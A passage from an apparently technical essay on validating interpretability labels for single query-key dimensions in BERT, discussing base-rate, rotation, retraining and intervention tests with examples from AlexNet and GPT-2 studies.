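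To test the noun–pronoun claim, one can fix the label using one text and then compute its ratio in others, such as news, dialogue and fiction. The label fails if the ratio falls to about 1. Raw shares are not enough, because dialogue contains more pronouns than most writing. Many BERT dimensions received different part-of-speech labels in the two stories, but without base rates one cannot tell whether the labels failed or the stories used different words.

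Mixing several kinds of text is a weaker safeguard. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its top examples from the Pile, a large collection of varied texts, and each set included examples from at least two parts of the collection. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misinterpreted if its highest values occurred in only one kind of text. When all the parts are searched together, those where the neuron has lower values hardly appear among the top examples, so the label remains untested on them.

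### Rotation

In BERT, multiplying all of a head's recorded queries and keys by the same random rotation doesn't change any score. The rotation test does this with many random rotations, each time labeling the 64 new coordinates in the same way as the old ones and comparing the two sets of ratios. If the labels for the new coordinates are as good as those for the old ones, the preference for nouns and pronouns is a property of the head, not of the particular dimension.

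Suppose a head's queries have 64 dimensions, and its average query at nouns differs from its average query at other words by a vector of length L. In a random set of 64 perpendicular axes, the difference is about L/8 along a typical axis and about L/3 along the axis where it is largest. Any set of axes is therefore quite likely to include a coordinate that seems to respond to nouns.

Two well-known studies of image models reached opposite conclusions about whether the original axes are special. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) examined networks that classify handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. It compared the images that produced the largest values for single units with those that did so for random directions. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common with one another as those for a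 single unit.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored AlexNet's units against images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image locations where its value was in the top 0.5%. The unit's score for a concept was the area where these locations overlapped with the concept, divided by the total area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector for that concept if the score exceeded 0.04. Randomly rotating a layer's 256 units reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%.

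The studies disagree because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images and judged by eye whether they shared something, while Bau and colleagues checked the match with concept labels across the whole dataset. The longer version of the latter study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), shows how both results can be true. One rotated coordinate had top images that consistently showed heads, but it matched the head labels less well over the whole dataset. Nearly any direction can have top examples that look alike, but the trained axes are much better at picking out one concept across all the images.

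BERT gives the same result as AlexNet when people judge only the top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators agreed that there was a pattern for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions. The part-of-speech labels for query-key dimensions also rely only on the largest values, so a rotated head could well produce equally convincing labels.

The 80% drop in AlexNet does not show that BERT's query-key axes are special too, because they lack the separate nonlinear function on each unit that encourages AlexNet to align concepts with single units. Training matters too, since batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily.

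In models with RoPE, the test can only rotate coordinates within each frequency plane, so it can show whether a coordinate is special within its plane. Passing the test shows only that the dimension is special in this set of weights. Yao and colleagues measure a claim's strength by the largest group of changes under which it remains true. By that standard, a label that no longer holds after rotating the head is weak. It would be more interesting if another training run produced the same dimension.

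### Retraining

The retraining test checks whether a unit has a counterpart in a model with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran it on feed-forward neurons in five versions of GPT-2. For each neuron in one version, they measured correlations over 100 million tokens and found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. The best of thousands of candidates will correlate fairly well by chance, so they subtracted the neuron's best correlation with a randomly remixed layer. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

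Only 4.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 Small and 1,253 of the 98,304 in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) passed. Those that passed usually had clear meanings. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts. The universal neurons were typically inactive but occasionally had very high values, while the values of the others roughly followed a bell curve.

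Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five versions of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71% between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, and most neurons that had become universal stayed so. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, whereas zeroing all the others reportedly changed them very little. The second result is surprising and needs replication, because the others make up about 94% of the feed-forward neurons. Universal neurons in the first layer had a much larger effect than those in later layers.

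Query-key dimensions have no nonlinear function of their own, so they will probably do worse than feed-forward neurons. Tran and colleagues' comparison of two BERT training runs also suggests this. For whole heads, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares attention score matrices across training runs. These matrices have one entry per pair of tokens, so they can be compared directly even if the heads use different coordinates.

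The same idea works for single dimensions, because a product matrix also has one cell per pair of tokens. The cosine similarity between the product matrices of dimension i in one model and dimension j in another is

cos(q[i], q′[j]) · cos(k[i], k′[j])

where q[i] and k[i] list the first dimension's query and key entries over the text, and q′[j] and k′[j] list the second's. One should centre the keys first, so that a shared constant does not create a match. If the queries have a cosine of 0.7 and the keys also have 0.7, the product matrices have a cosine of only 0.49. As in the GPT-2 study, the best match has to beat the best match in a randomly rotated head.

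Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet from three other random starting points and found similar numbers of concept detectors each time, but this does not show that the same detectors recurred. If L8H2D51 has no counterpart in other training runs, its label may still be correct for the published BERT, but the unit would not be something BERT models generally learn.

### Information present and information used

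A dimension can carry information that the model never uses. Suppose its query entry is 2 at nouns and 0 elsewhere, while its key entry is 3 at every token. The query entry identifies nouns perfectly, so the dimension would pass a test for part-of-speech information. But for any given query, the product of the two entries is the same for every key, so the dimension has no effect on attention.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) studied this difference in the 768 coordinates of the word vectors in multilingual BERT. They ranked the coordinates by how much they reveal about grammatical properties such as tense and gender. Two rankings used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from the coordinates. A third compared each coordinate's average value for words with different labels, such as past and present tense.

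One of the probes, which assumes that values follow bell curves, gave the best ranking for reading a property from a few coordinates, but the simple ranking worked better for changing the model's predictions. For English tense in the last layer, shifting the top 30 coordinates in the simple ranking made the model predict the right word in the wrong tense 46% of the time. Shifting the top 120 in the bell-curve ranking did so 41% of the time. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the coordinates that best reveal a property need not be the ones the model uses.

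However, the comparison is biased towards the simple ranking. That ranking chooses coordinates by the difference between their averages, and the intervention shifts each coordinate in proportion to the same difference, so the top-ranked coordinates get the largest shifts. Some of the ranking's advantage could come from pushing the vector further rather than from finding coordinates that the model uses more.

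The type of intervention also affected their results. For Spanish gender in layer 2, setting 50 coordinates to zero gave an error rate of 1% and never produced the right word in the wrong gender. Shifting the same 50 coordinates towards the other gender gave an error rate of 49%, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. However, the shifts were up to eight times the difference between the two averages, so they may have produced vectors that never occur with real text.

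For the noun–pronoun dimension, the researcher should predict the effect before intervening. If the claim is right, replacing the query entries at nouns with their average at other words should reduce attention from nouns to pronouns more than attention to other words. It should also affect predictions that depend on this attention, which could, for example, help BERT predict "actress" rather than "actor" for a hidden word when the text contains "she". An equally large change in a random direction of the same head should have less effect. If nothing happens, the dimension may still be in use, because other dimensions or heads can compensate.

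### Interventions that create their own effect

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies subspace patching, which runs a model on one input but replaces the part of its internal vector along a chosen direction with the same part from a run on another input. The paper illustrates the problem with a network whose three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x for an input x. The network outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so its output is x.

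The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0. If we give the network the input 1 and patch from the input 5 along the direction halfway between these two units, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as if that direction carried the input to the output, although only the third unit normally does.

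Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as the one about Mary and John. They trained a direction so that patching it would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. They then measured how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All of a feed-forward layer | −8% |
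| One direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| All of the residual stream | 123.6% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part the next weights ignore | 127.5% |

Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction in it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that has no effect by itself. The residual-stream direction passed the same check and agrees with earlier work on how GPT-2 solves the task, so subspace patching can also find genuine features.

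Single query-key dimensions can also produce this illusion. For example, a head might have two dimensions, with a query of (0, 0) for a verb and (2, −2) for a noun, and a key of (2, 1) for token A and (−1, −2) for token B.

| Query | Unscaled score with A | Unscaled score with B |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 0 | 0 |
| Noun | 2 | 2 |
| Verb, with dimension 1 copied from the noun | 4 | −2 |

The noun and the verb each attend equally to A and B, because the two dimensions cancel out. Copying only dimension 1 from the noun's query to the verb's gives A about 70 times the attention weight of B. A researcher might conclude that the head uses dimension 1 to direct attention from nouns to A, which it never does. Copying the noun's whole query leaves the attention weights unchanged, which would reveal the mistake. When copying one dimension has a much larger effect than copying the whole query, there is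 reason to check whether other dimensions normally cancel that effect.

### Tests that query-key studies have not run

Two studies, one of BERT and one of the speech model Wav2Vec2.0, labelled query-key dimensions by the tokens that gave each dimension its largest products. Neither study applied most of these tests to its labels.

| Test of the labels | BERT, parts of speech | Wav2Vec2.0, phonemes |
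|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Not run | Not run |
| New text | Two stories, with different labels for many dimensions | Two stories, with similar labels in selected examples |
| Rotation | Not run | Not run |
| Retraining | Not run | Not run |
| Intervention | Not run | Not run |

The speech study's cross-story control tested the match with the brain but did not test the phoneme labels. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether their pairings recur in other models, such as GPT-3. Training a second BERT from different random starting weights would test this more directly, since nothing else would differ.

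Zhao et al. and Jin et al. intervened on query and key coordinates but did not label them individually, so their experiments cannot show that any one coordinate represents a noun, a pronoun or a vowel.

The base-rate and rotation tests would be the easiest to add because they need only the queries and keys that the original studies already computed. But at a 5% significance threshold, about 460 of BERT's 9,216 dimensions would pass a single test by chance. Researchers should therefore use one text to choose the dimension and its label, and run the tests on another.
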